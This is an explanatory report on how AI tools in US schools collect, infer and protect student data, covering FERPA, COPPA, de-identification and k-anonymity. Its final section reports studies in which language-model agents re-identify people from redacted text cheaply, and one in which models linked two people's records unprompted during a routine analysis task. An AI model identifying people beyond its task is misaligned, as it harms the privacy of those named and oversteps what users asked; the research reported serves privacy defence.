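# Student data in AI-enabled schools: what is collected, how it is protected, and the rights students and parents demand

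## How student data moves between schools, families and companies

Student data is any information about an identifiable student, whether the student provided it, software recorded it or someone inferred it from other data. K-12 schools in the United States (kindergarten to grade 12, roughly ages 5 to 18) have long kept such records, including attendance, grades, vaccinations and who may pick a child up. For most of the twentieth century, these records were on paper in the school building. Schools now keep them largely in software that private companies run, and the software also records new information, such as how long a child spent on a question and how many tries it took.

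Schools now use AI in tutoring programs, chatbots, grading aids and laptop-monitoring software. A chatbot differs from an online gradebook mainly in the data it can collect, because a gradebook holds only what its fields allow, while a child can type anything into a chatbot. The child also cannot easily decline to use the chatbot, because attendance is compulsory and the tool comes with the assignment.

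### Who handles the data

Students are the source of the data but have the least say over it. Parents hold most of the legal rights until the student turns 18, but they often have incomplete information. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US parents say their teen uses chatbots, while a larger share of teens say they use them.

Teachers choose many of the tools, some from a list approved by the school district and others that they find on their own and open with a free account. The polling firm Gallup surveyed 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026 and found that 18 percent had received formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI. On using it for one-on-one instruction and tutoring, 69 percent had received no guidance of any kind (Malek Ash and Senseman, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*). The National Education Association, the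 largest US teachers' union, advises teachers in *Student and Educator Data Privacy* (2025) to tell families which tools a class is using. It also advises them to review what data an AI tool collects, how the company stores it and who has access, which is a lot of reading for someone who teaches five classes a day.

The district is the local public body that runs a group of schools. It signs the contracts, issues the laptops and accounts, and keeps each child's official record in a database called a student information system. Above it, the state education agency collects enrolment, attendance and test results, mostly to fund and judge schools. Central collection can go much further. In England every pupil gets a permanent number, and the national government has kept named pupil records indefinitely since 2002, according to *From Playground to Database*, an article by the London campaign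 group Privacy International.

The vendors that supply schools with software and services rarely do everything themselves. The vendor of an AI tutor usually rents computers from a cloud host such as Amazon or Microsoft. It usually also rents the AI from a model supplier such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The supplier's large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it, writes the tutor's replies. Privacy lawyers call a company to which a vendor passes data in this way a subprocessor.

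### One question to an AI tutor

Suppose a twelve-year-old using a school laptop asks an AI tutor why 3/4 + 1/6 isn't 4/10, adding that she has dyslexia and may have misread it. The details vary by product, but her question usually takes a similar route.

The vendor of an AI tutor has some data about a student before she types anything. When a district sets up the tutor, its student information system sends the vendor a class list, typically with names, school email addresses, grade levels and teachers. US law has exceptions for schools that usually let a district do this without asking parents.

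When a student submits a question to an AI tool, the laptop sends it to the vendor's servers, along with her account, the time, and technical details such as the browser and network address. If the district runs monitoring software on the laptop, a second company may receive the question too. The vendor's software then adds to the question instructions (explain step by step, don't give the answer outright), the earlier part of the conversation, and perhaps lines from a memory file, which holds what the tool saves about a user between sessions.

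All of this goes to the model supplier. A careful vendor replaces the child's name with a code, but this doesn't change the text of the question, so the supplier still receives the mention of dyslexia along with the question about fractions.

Within seconds, the supplier's computers return a hint about turning both fractions into twelfths. The supplier's contract with the vendor determines whether the supplier then deletes the exchange, keeps it for some weeks to look for abuse, or uses it to improve its models. The parent never sees that contract, and the district may not have asked for it.

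The vendor's software then shows the hint to the child and stores the question and reply in a database on the cloud host's servers. It also logs telemetry, the technical data on how people use a product, such as clicks, timings and errors, and sometimes sends those logs through another company. After a week of such questions, the software may mark the child as weak on unlike denominators and show this on the teacher's dashboard. This judgement is also student data, even though nobody entered it.

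Teachers can read the dashboard and often the chat transcript, and district administrators can usually open both. The state agency normally receives neither and sees only a test score in the spring. Parents get nothing unless the school provides a login or they ask, and those who ask may face a dispute over whether a chat transcript is part of their child's official record. A vendor, a cloud host and quite possibly a model supplier now hold copies of one question the student typed, and the family has never dealt with any of them.

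If the same child asks a consumer chatbot the same question at home, the company deals with her directly under its own terms of service. No school contract applies, and no district can ask the company to delete anything.

### How many students, teachers and tools

Much schoolwork probably takes that shorter route. In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey from February and March 2026, 56 percent of K-12 students aged 14 and over used AI at least weekly in their daily lives. Only 28 percent said their school provided AI tools for schoolwork, but 49 percent could access such tools on a school computer, up from 36 percent a year earlier. The survey included 656 K-12 students, with a margin of error of ±5.4 percentage points.

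Homework is the better measure here. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) uses data from the American Youth Panel run by RAND, a US research institute. Between May and December 2025, the share of students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48 to 62 percent, according to eSchool News' summary, *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). Among high schoolers it rose from 49 to 63 percent, according to the trade news site K-12 Dive. The gap between these figures and Gallup's 28 percent is hard to explain unless many students do homework with services their school did not choose. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of the gap is a guess.

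RAND and Gallup also disagree about the trend. Gallup found young people's use of AI roughly flat from 2025 to 2026. RAND's newest survey, of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teens aged 12 to 18, found fast growth over the same two years, with higher-income families ahead (Diliberti, 2026, *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children*). Age may explain part of the difference, since Gallup's headline figure covers people aged 14 to 29, including many who have left school.

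Teachers' use of AI is steadier. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 59 percent of K-12 educators used AI tools last year. Malek Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* gave almost the same share, six in ten, for 2024-25, when 32 percent used AI at least weekly. Education Week's own research also found that use had levelled off, as Langreo described in November in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026). The sharp rise came earlier. In spring 2025, 53 percent of English, maths and science teachers told RAND that they used AI for planning or teaching, up more than 25 percentage points on the previous year, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025).

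CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of school technology leaders, found that 64 percent of districts used AI in their operations, up from 37 percent a year before. It also found that 41 percent had AI initiatives for instructional platforms.

AI tools are a small part of the software schools use. US districts accessed an average of 2,982 distinct education tools in the 2024-25 school year, and the average student accessed 48. Hurkadli and Stewart (2026) cite both numbers in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, a Brookings Institution commentary, and observe that each tool may bring a new vendor, user agreement and database for the district to manage. The numbers match those in *The EdTech Top 40*, a yearly ranking by Instructure, which sells learning software to schools. Instructure followed 3.7 million students and 546,000 educators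 from September 2024 to the end of May 2025 and logged more than 64 billion interactions, or about 15,000 per person. The district average had risen by nearly 9 percent in a year and the student average from 45 to 48, according to eSchool News' *Districts are more selective about edtech tools* (2025).

ClassLink's *Despite Push to Pare Back Ed Tech* notes that Instructure gathered its data with a browser extension, so its count of 2,982 tools covers those that students and staff opened, whether or not the district had bought or checked them. Some may be websites that ask for no login and collect very little data about anyone. The districts all run Instructure's extension, so they are not a random sample of the country. The count still matters for privacy because a company can collect a child's data from a tool that no official reviewed. ChatGPT entered the top 40 tools that year.

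### The laws in outline

Several US laws cover parts of the route that student data takes from a child's keyboard to the company that supplies the AI model, but no single law covers all of it. The laws also differ in whom they bind.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) controls who may see education records at schools and education agencies that receive federal education money. Education records are records that relate directly to a student and that a school, or a party acting for it, maintains. FERPA protects students of every age, but parents hold the rights until the student turns 18 or enters college.

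The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment of 1978 (PPRA) applies when schools that take federal money survey students about matters such as religion, family income, mental health or sexual behaviour. Schools must give students and their parents notice and a chance to refuse, and for some surveys must first get their written consent.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) binds companies that run online services for children under 13 or know that such a child is using their service. This includes for-profit vendors that supply schools, but not public schools. The law does not protect students who are 13 or older, such as ninth-graders.

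State student-privacy laws mostly regulate vendors. Many are modeled on California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), which bars companies from selling K-12 students' information, using it to target advertising, or building student profiles for non-educational purposes. Each law protects students in its own state, and Hurkadli and Stewart count at least 20 other states with protections similar to California's.

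The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and binds almost any organisation that handles personal data about people in the EU. It covers both the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. In the fractions example, the school would normally be the controller and the tutor's vendor the processor. The GDPR protects people of all ages and gives children extra protection.

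### inBloom and the start of the dispute

Most of the state laws date from after 2013, in good part because of the failure of a project called inBloom. inBloom was a nonprofit that opened in early 2013 with about $100 million, most of it from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. It offered states and districts a shared cloud database. Schools kept their records in many systems that did not work together, and every new learning app needed its own connection to each system. With inBloom, a district would load its records once and then decide which apps could use them.

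inBloom's database could hold about 400 kinds of information about a child, including disabilities, discipline and family relationships. Amazon hosted it, and a subsidiary of Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation had built much of the software. Parents in several states objected, and a group in New York was especially well organised. They said that nobody had asked them, that they could not opt their children out, and that companies would profit from the records. inBloom replied that it would not sell data and that districts stayed in control. But it conceded in its privacy policy that it could not guarantee the security of the data it stored, and parents quoted that line widely.

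States withdrew from inBloom one after another. In spring 2014, New York's legislature barred the state education department from giving student data to services like it, and in April inBloom announced that it would close. No theft of its records had come to light. Parents had objected to the data-sharing arrangement itself, which its builders seem not to have expected.

California passed SOPIPA later the same year. It is unclear whether companies ended up with less student data. Parents had defeated one large, easily identified database, but districts went on connecting their records to vendors one product at a time, which is much harder to see or campaign against.

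The questions inBloom parents asked are still open, and AI tools have made several of them harder to answer. What counts as student data when software can infer facts that nobody entered? Does removing names protect children, or can they still be identified? Who may consent for a child, the parent or the school, and does that consent cover improving a product or training an AI model? How closely may a school monitor a student's laptop, and is it fair to collect so much data from children who cannot refuse? What do families lose when hackers steal data from a school or vendor? Students and parents have asked to know what data companies hold and to see, correct and delete it. How much of this can they now do? And who enforces a company's promises, whether they are in a statute or in a contract, like the ten data and safety rules Microsoft accepted in a September 2026 agreement with the American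 Federation of Teachers?

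## What student data are and what AI tools collect

The AI tutor's vendor got three kinds of data from the fractions question: the child's own words, a log of how she used the tutor and a judgement about her maths. Privacy researchers commonly sort personal data into these same categories of what people provide, what a tool records and what someone infers. US law mostly doesn't make this distinction, which causes much of the confusion about what counts as student data.

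### Given, observed and inferred data

Given data is what a person provides on purpose, such as an essay, a prompt, a spoken answer, or a class list that a district uploads. Observed data is what software records as a student works, such as keystrokes, time spent on a question, rough location based on an internet address or, with a webcam, where the student is looking. Inferred data is a conclusion that software or a person draws from other data, such as a reading level, a mood, or a likely disability.

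One activity can produce provided, observed and inferred data. When a student reads a passage aloud to a reading program, she provides her voice, the program records her pauses and mistakes, and the vendor may infer her reading grade, nervousness or possible dyslexia.

Observations of students also quickly become inferences about them. The U.S. Department of Education's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014) discusses metadata, which is data that gives context to other data. Its examples include how many attempts a student made at a task and how long the mouse hovered over an item, "potentially indicating indecision". The hovering is measured, but the indecision is a guess about the student's state of mind, since she may have been looking away from the screen.

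Even sparse logs allow inferences about students. *Thematic and Task-Based Categorization of K-12 GenAI Usages with Hierarchical Topic Modeling* (2025) covers a national pilot of ChatGPT in the schools of a small German-speaking European country. The researchers received only four items for each message: a conversation number, whether the user or the AI wrote it, the text and the time. They could still tell from the times that students used the tool almost exclusively during school hours.

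Adaptive programs, which choose the next exercise according to how the student is doing, often make their inferences with a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. The program holds an estimate of the probability that a student has mastered a skill and revises it after every answer. Suppose the estimate for adding fractions starts at 40 percent. The program assumes that a student who has the skill still gets 10 percent of questions wrong, and that a student who lacks it guesses 20 percent right. After a wrong answer, the new estimate is

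(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percent. A right answer would have raised it to 75 percent. (Most versions then add a little for what the student may have learned from the attempt.) The word "weak" on a teacher's dashboard can rest on a few steps of this kind. The formula also cannot tell a dyslexic child who misread the numbers from a child who cannot add fractions, because both gave a wrong answer.

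A student can remember what she typed, but she rarely sees the keystroke log or the estimate, so she cannot object if they are wrong.

### What each type of tool collects

Vendors' contracts and privacy terms are the best public evidence of what AI tools collect, though they show what a company may collect and not always what it does. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons online, sells school districts an AI tutor called Khanmigo. Its *Data Privacy Addendum* (2025) with a school district in Avondale, Arizona, includes a checklist of data types. Khan Academy ticked the student's name, date of birth, school, grade level, teachers' names, district ID number and username. It also ticked internet addresses, cookies, online communications and data on how the student uses the site. Gender, school email address, survey responses and standardised test scores are optional. The boxes for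 race, family income, health, disability, discipline, attendance and course grades are blank.

The checklist suits a gradebook better than a chatbot. Khan Academy left the box for student writing blank but ticked a line below it for "use and engagement with Khanmigo", with a note that students' chats produce content of their own. The blank disability box is a bigger problem, because if a student types that she has dyslexia, Khan Academy holds disability information. The company tells learners not to put personal data in their messages. In *How is my child's privacy and security protected*, it also tells parents that it does not share names and personal information with the suppliers of its AI models, though what a child writes is harder to filter.

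General chatbots collect the same kind of text, but a different company may hold it. Khan Academy receives no names or email addresses from people who use Khanmigo Lite, a lighter version of its tutor that runs inside ChatGPT. The conversation is between the student and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A chatbot may also keep a memory file, which can store a student's passing remark as a lasting fact about them.

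Many chatbots in schools serve teachers and get students' data from them. Colleague AI, a planning assistant that runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, had more than 15,000 active users when researchers studied it for *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025). The company logs what teachers type and what the AI replies, with identities removed, for research and improvement. Teachers type a good deal about their students. For example, a teacher interviewed for *Relief or displacement?* (2025) gave an AI tool a student's special-education test scores, without the student's name, and asked which areas to work on.

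Adaptive courseware depends most on observed data. The Education Department's 2014 guidance describes a tutoring program that records time spent online, success rates, keystrokes, and whether the student used a phone or a desktop computer. Khan Academy personalises lessons using each user's learning activity "and associated insights", general location, and device data. The "insights" are inferences, and the company's explanation does not list them individually.

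An automated grader takes in a student's essay and a marking guide and returns a score and comments about the student's work. Scans of handwritten work also capture the student's handwriting, which teachers may not think of as sensitive. Federal student-privacy rules under FERPA count handwriting as a biometric record, meaning a biological or behavioural trait that software can use to recognise a person. Vendors are not always clear about what this means for schools. Anthropic launched a Claude for Teachers program in summer 2026, and in August it clarified that teachers who upload student work might still break FERPA unless their district has approved it (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, Education Week).

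Meeting transcription tools record everyone in the room, including people who never opened the tool. They transcribe the speech and usually summarize it, and some make a voiceprint of each speaker to identify who said what. The searchable transcript of a meeting about a child's special-education plan may include a diagnosis, a parent's account of life at home and a teacher's doubts.

Some platforms reserve the right to collect much more. The National Education Policy Center (NEPC, 2025) republished a campaigner's essay that lists the data types in one education company's privacy policy, including mental disabilities, immunisation records, treatment providers, allergies and indicators of social and emotional learning. The essay does not name the company, and one policy cannot show what is typical. But *We'll Fix It Later* (Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) also describes education platforms as holding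 behavioural logs, disability records and academic histories.

### Three definitions

FERPA protects education records, which are records that relate directly to a student and that a school or its agent maintains. The federal regulations, published in eCFR's *What definitions apply to these regulations?*, define a record as any information "recorded in any way", so its form does not matter. The U.S. Department of Education's *What is an education record?* gives grades, class lists, health records and discipline files as examples, and email as one possible medium. The regulations exclude notes that a teacher keeps as a private memory aid and shows only to a substitute.

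Neither the statute nor the regulations define "maintain". The U.S. Supreme Court came closest to defining it in *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), a case about students marking one another's work. Kristja Falvo, a parent, complained that the practice embarrassed her children and released their records without her consent. A federal appeals court agreed with her, but all nine justices sided with the school district. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the Court that to maintain something is to keep, preserve or retain it. He took the word to suggest records kept in a filing cabinet in a records room or on "a permanent secure database", and concluded that a classmate who holds a quiz for a few moments does not maintain it.

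Kennedy also drew on FERPA's requirements that schools log who has asked to see each student's records and offer a hearing to parents who dispute the records' accuracy. The Court doubted that Congress wanted hearings over every spelling test. But it decided only that a peer-graded paper is not an education record before the teacher has collected it and recorded the grade. It left open whether FERPA protects individual assignments after students hand them in, which is the question that matters most for AI tools.

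Courts have since split over digital messages. In 2009 a federal court in California ruled in *S.A. v. Tulare County Office of Education* that only emails placed in a student's permanent file were education records. Nevada's Supreme Court later held that student emails are maintained under FERPA. *Are Student Emails Maintained Under FERPA?*, the law firm Thompson Coburn's analysis of the Nevada ruling, describes the *Owasso* remarks about central files as informative but not binding. Cody Venzke argued in written testimony to a US House committee that education records reach far beyond the central file.

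COPPA's equivalent term is "personal information". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the law, widened the term in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. Names, email addresses and Social Security numbers already counted. The FTC added other government identifiers, such as passport numbers, and biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, voiceprints, gait patterns and faceprints. Companies asked the FTC to count biometric identifiers only when a service uses them to recognise someone. The FTC refused, so a voiceprint counts if anyone could use it for that purpose. It did drop a proposal to cover all "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data", after critics objected that the phrase covered data that cannot identify a child.

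The definition also covers any information about a child or the child's parents that the service collects online from the child and combines with an identifier on the list. This makes COPPA much broader than the list suggests, though only for young children and only for data that comes from them.

The American Federation of Teachers and Microsoft agreed on a wider definition in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The union runs the academy, which trains teachers, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The standard defines Student Data as any information directly related to an identifiable student, including prompts, AI outputs tied to a student, behavioural patterns, location, device identifiers, memory files, audio and visual data, and metadata. Schools and vendors are to treat doubtful cases as Student Data. A second term,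 Covered Data, also includes data that teachers and administrators generate when they use the tools.

The standard does not count telemetry as Covered Data once the vendor has de-identified it, and how well de-identification protects people is a separate question. It also applies only to generative AI products that a company designs and markets primarily for education. General-purpose software for office work, communication and search is excluded, even when a school pays for it. This is a large gap in an otherwise broad definition, because students and teachers do much of their work in such software.

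### Five hard cases

The table shows how the definitions apply to data that do not look like traditional school records. The COPPA column applies when the child is under 13 and the law covers the commercial service. The last column applies when the district has added the AFT-Microsoft standard to its contract.

| Data | FERPA: education record? | COPPA: personal information? | AFT-Microsoft standard: Student Data? |
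|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log that only the vendor holds | Probably, if the vendor stores it on the school's behalf | Yes, if stored with the child's account | Yes |
| Seconds a pupil lingers on a page | Probably, while linked to the pupil | Yes, if combined with an identifier | Yes, until de-identified as telemetry |
| Inferred dyslexia flag | Yes, if the school or vendor keeps it under the pupil's name | Unsettled | Yes |
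| Teacher's prompt about an unnamed child | Only if people at the school could recognise the child | No, because the teacher typed it | Only if the child is identifiable, but it is Covered Data anyway |
| Classroom video | For pupils who are its focus | Usually not, if a teacher records it | Yes, but not in general-purpose software |

*Owasso* matters most for chat logs. A vendor that stores a term's conversations in a database keeps them in the ordinary sense of the word and does so for the school, unlike a student who grades a classmate's paper. The Education Department's 2014 guidance assumes that vendors can hold education records, since it requires schools to be able to give parents access to them. A district could reply that a log of every exchange is closer to daily classwork than to a registrar's file, and that the Court did not want hearings over classwork. The argument that chat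 logs are education records seems stronger, because the Court worried about the burden on teachers of tracking loose papers, and a database tracks chats automatically. The answer changes if the vendor deletes each chat as soon as the session ends, because then nobody maintains a record.

The Education Department treats metadata, such as the seconds a pupil spends on a page, as unprotected once a vendor has removed all direct and indirect identifiers. Until then, a record of that time stored under a pupil's account is information about that pupil, even if nobody looks at it.

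The dyslexia flag shows the weakness of a law that protects only what a service collects from a child. Before amending the COPPA rule, the FTC had concluded that the statute did not cover inferred data. A consumer group asked it to cover inferences explicitly and industry groups asked it to exclude them, but the FTC did neither. It explained that COPPA cannot cover inferences from sources other than a child, which leaves open whether it covers those an AI tutor draws from the child's own answers. A parent could argue that the flag is the child's answers in condensed form, while a vendor could argue that it collected only the answers and produced the flag itself. FERPA avoids this problem because it applies to a record regardless of its source.

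Under FERPA, information in the teacher's prompt identifies a student if a reasonable person in the school community, without personal knowledge of the circumstances, could pick out the student with reasonable certainty. The standard can therefore protect a prompt that doesn't name the student. In a school of 900, "a seventh-grader who reads at third-grade level" would identify nobody, but "our only seventh-grader who uses a wheelchair" would identify a student. The exclusion for private notes probably doesn't apply, since the prompt goes to a vendor as soon as the teacher presses enter.

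According to the U.S. Department of Education's *When is a photo or video of a student an education record*, a classroom video relates directly to a student who is its focus, who is disciplined because of it, or who has a seizure on camera, but not to students who merely appear in the background. The same guidance treats a recording of a faculty meeting as directly related to a student whose grades the teachers discuss, which would also apply to an AI transcript. Under COPPA, a video that shows a child is personal information, but the law covers it only if it is collected from the child, for instance when the child switches on a webcam in a learning app. If the teacher records the lesson in an ordinary video-meeting program, the AFT-Microsoft standard probably does not apply either, because such programs are general-purpose products.

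### Data minimisation and personalisation

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what the stated purpose needs. The GDPR makes this a general legal duty in Europe, but US law requires it only in part. COPPA bars a service from making a child disclose more than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. FERPA has no equivalent, because it regulates who may see a school's records and leaves the school to decide how much to record.

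The AFT-Microsoft standard is closer to the European rule. A vendor may collect only what is "strictly necessary" to deliver the product the district bought. Without the district's written approval, the vendor may not log keystrokes, monitor attention continuously, build long-term profiles, track precise location or collect biometrics, including gaze and inferred emotion.

Khan Academy's terms show how minimisation works in practice. The company tells districts not to send it Social Security numbers, medical information or personal contact details. It typically deletes accounts after two years of inactivity, but when a district's contract ends, students' accounts stay open unless the district asks in writing for the data to be deleted. For chats, Khan Academy leaves much of the minimisation to users, telling them not to enter personal, sensitive or confidential information into its AI tools.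 This is a lot to expect of a ten-year-old, and it conflicts with good tutoring, because a human tutor would want to know that the child in the fractions example has dyslexia.

Vendors mainly offer personalisation in return for student data. Software that adapts to a student needs a record of that student, and more data usually improves its estimates. In the fractions calculation, one wrong answer took the estimate from 40 percent to 8. Ten answers would give a steadier figure, and the time spent on each might help to separate a careless slip from a real gap. A history of reading difficulties might explain the errors better than either. Each addition can be justified on its own, and there is no obvious point at which the vendor has enough. MIT RAISE's *Securing Student Data in the Age of Generative AI*, a guide from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology education initiative, warns that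 AI platforms have a "strong incentive for heightened data collection". It recommends making platforms responsible for limiting collection, so that families do not have to work through legal documents.

Data minimisation is a weaker rule than it sounds, because the vendor usually describes the purpose used to judge which data are necessary. Khan Academy calls personalisation "inherent in the learning experience we deliver". On that description, a student's learning history is necessary, whereas a plain set of exercises would not need it. Purposes can also change after collection. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, promises in its *Student Data Policy* to give schools notice and a choice before it uses student data in a materially different way from the one it disclosed.

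Microsoft's exception to the standard follows the same logic. Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress help students practise presentations, and a program cannot comment on someone's delivery without analysing it. The agreement therefore exempts both from the list of barred practices, provided that the student starts the activity and the software processes only what the coaching needs. This is reasonable for a public-speaking coach, but a company selling a "focus coach" could use the same argument to justify tracking pupils' eyes, and a district would have to decide whether it wanted the product at all.

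The standard treats memory differently by requiring that, where a district asks for these controls, users can switch memory off without losing access to the tool. A vendor therefore cannot claim that it needs a memory file to provide the service. Similarly, the blank boxes in Khan Academy's Arizona contract show that its tutor, which the company describes as inherently personal, runs without a student's race, family income, health records, attendance or course grades. The district can also leave out test scores.

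## De-identified data and how students can be recognised again

A vendor needs to know who a student is to choose the right lesson for her, but it usually doesn't need her name to find out which lessons work. Companies and districts therefore often remove names and other identifiers from data before analysing or sharing them. Good de-identification makes it very hard to trace a record to a child. But privacy laws and contracts usually treat de-identified data as if they were no longer about anyone, so a student whose data are poorly de-identified can still be recognised and also loses most of her legal protection.

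### Aggregate, pseudonymous and de-identified data

Aggregate data describe groups, such as the share of a school's fifth-graders who passed a maths test. Pseudonymous data keep a separate record for each student but replace the student's name with a code. Anyone who has the list matching codes to names can identify the students. De-identified data contain no names or other identifiers, and nobody can reasonably recognise a person from them. A coded record can meet that standard, but only if the recipient cannot get the list and the rest of the record does not reveal who the student is.

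Even aggregate data can reveal a fact about one child. Suppose a class of 20 averages 70 on a test, one student leaves, and the school then reports an average of 71 for the other 19. Anyone who sees both averages can work out that the student who left scored 51 (20 × 70 − 19 × 71). Schools and agencies therefore often withhold figures for small groups, a practice called suppression. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, cites US Department of Education guidance that statisticians consider three people the absolute minimum for a published group, and that some use a minimum of five or ten.

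*Data De-Identification* (Polonetsky, 2015) explained that student privacy laws, including FERPA and California's SOPIPA, usually contain a major exception for de-identified data. Polonetsky led the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that Education Week (2015) described as closely aligned with industry. The forum held that FERPA does not cover "appropriately de-identified" student information, but Education Week noted that the law left considerable room for disagreement about this.

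Under FERPA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a school, or a vendor that received records from it, may release student records without a parent's consent after two steps. It must first remove all personally identifiable information. It must then make a "reasonable determination" that nobody can identify a student from what is left, taking into account earlier releases and other reasonably available information. The regulation does not require an outside expert to check the decision or anyone to tell the family.

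The eCFR definition of personally identifiable information includes indirect identifiers, such as a date or place of birth, and anything "linked or linkable" to a student. It also covers information requested by someone who the school reasonably believes already knows whose record it is. If a reporter asks for the file of "the quarterback suspended last week", deleting his name would not de-identify the file.

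A separate rule in the regulations, reproduced online in EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure*, lets a school attach a code to each de-identified record so that researchers can follow the same student over time. The code must not be based on a Social Security number or other personal information, and the school must not disclose how it assigns the codes.

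The test does not account for what people could work out from personal knowledge of the circumstances. This is a serious weakness in schools, because classmates, neighbours and a parent's former partner often have that knowledge and are also the most likely to be curious.

### k-anonymity

The best-known measure of this risk is k-anonymity. It is based on quasi-identifiers, which are traits that do not name a person but that others may know, such as grade, sex and home language. A set of records is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. In a 5-anonymous file, someone who knows these traits about a student cannot narrow her down to fewer than five records.

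Small groups make de-identification hard. A hypothetical school might have 600 students in six equal grades, of whom half are girls, 10 percent are English learners and 4 percent have a particular disability.

| Traits in the record | Expected number of students |
|---|---|
| Grade 7 | 100 |
| Grade 7, girl | 50 |
| Grade 7, girl, English learner | 5 |
| Grade 7, girl, English learner, has the disability | 0.2 |

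The last figure is 600 × 1/6 × 1/2 × 0.10 × 0.04. Suppose one girl fits all four traits. Each of the 99 other students in her grade has a 0.2 percent chance of fitting the other three as well (1/2 × 0.10 × 0.04). The chance that none of them does is 0.998⁹⁹, or about 82 percent, so the four traits would probably be enough to single out her record in a file with no names.

This calculation assumes that the traits are independent, so that English learners are as likely as anyone else to have the disability, but traits often go together. If 12 percent of English learners had the disability, the expected number would rise to 0.6 and the girl's chance of being the only one would fall to about 55 percent.

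The school could make the file safer by removing or blurring traits, but the file would lose much of its value. Dropping grade and sex still leaves an average of only 2.4 English learners with the disability in the whole school. To reach groups of five, the school would have to drop either the language column or the disability column, and a researcher studying support for these children needs both.

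k-anonymity also fails to hide a fact that everyone in a group shares. If all five matching students failed algebra, an outsider learns that the girl failed without knowing which record is hers. A stricter rule called l-diversity requires the sensitive facts within each group to vary. *An Approach to Improve k-Anonymization Practices in Educational Data Mining* notes that this is sometimes impossible for small datasets, which describes many schools.

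Using this method, Harvard and MIT made the records of 476,532 students on their online course platform, edX, 5-anonymous to comply with FERPA, then published them. They left out about a fifth of the students to do so. But they had protected several sets of traits separately, and when Cohen combined the sets, 7.1 percent of the students were unique. Some of these matches were uncertain because many students had never given their sex, birth year or education. Allowing for those gaps cut the share to 1.9 percent, or 9,125 people.

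Cohen then tried to find some of them. He picked 135 students whose course certificates, alone or with one other trait, made them stand out. He paid $119.95 for a month of LinkedIn's recruiting service and searched for people who listed the same certificates. He matched three, with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95 percent. Each had also enrolled in a course without completing it, which people would be unlikely to put on a public profile. Three out of 135 is a low rate, and these were online learners with LinkedIn pages, not schoolchildren. Still, privacy specialists had prepared this file with legal advice, and most school districts have neither.

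Yacobson, Fuhrman and colleagues (2021), in *De-identification is Insufficient to Protect Student Privacy*, linked de-identified K-12 learning data to public information about schools and uncovered sensitive facts about students. For example, if a group of anonymous accounts is inactive on the day of a field trip listed in a school's calendar, an outsider could guess which class the accounts belong to.

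### Language models as detectives

Until recently, recognising someone from scattered facts took skill and patience. Language models that can search the web now do much of this work, using ordinary writing as well as tables of data.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tried to re-identify people from interviews that Anthropic had published about how people use AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Of 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and Li matched six of these to specific publications (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their transcripts and that the redaction was a courtesy, "not a privacy safeguard".

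In a larger test, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify each person. The agent named 226 correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. It cost $1 to $4 a person. The researchers acknowledge that people who openly link their profiles are much easier to find than most anonymous users.

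Removing names offers limited protection. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so that they could check whether models identified them correctly. The best five model set-ups named 47 to 48 percent of the people. Wen and Li then used standard software to mask names, places and organisations in 143 of the interviews, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3 percent of them. This sample included only people whom at least one model had already identified, so the figure does not apply to all 822 interviews. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a length of time, which the software was not designed to mask.

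Wen and Li got better results by replacing true details with plausible false ones, which cut average accuracy on the sample from 75 to 34 percent. This would ruin many educational records, since a teacher cannot use a reading history with invented facts in it. In a maths tutoring chat, a "12" may be a child's age or the answer to a sum, a problem that *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) calls numeric ambiguity.

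A model may also link records when nobody has asked it to identify anyone. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models two invented tables of ten records each, with one person in both, and a routine task such as finding what predicts customer spending. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70 to 80 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 0 to 25 percent. Telling the models to protect privacy cut the rate to 7 percent or less for both, but made the analysis somewhat worse.

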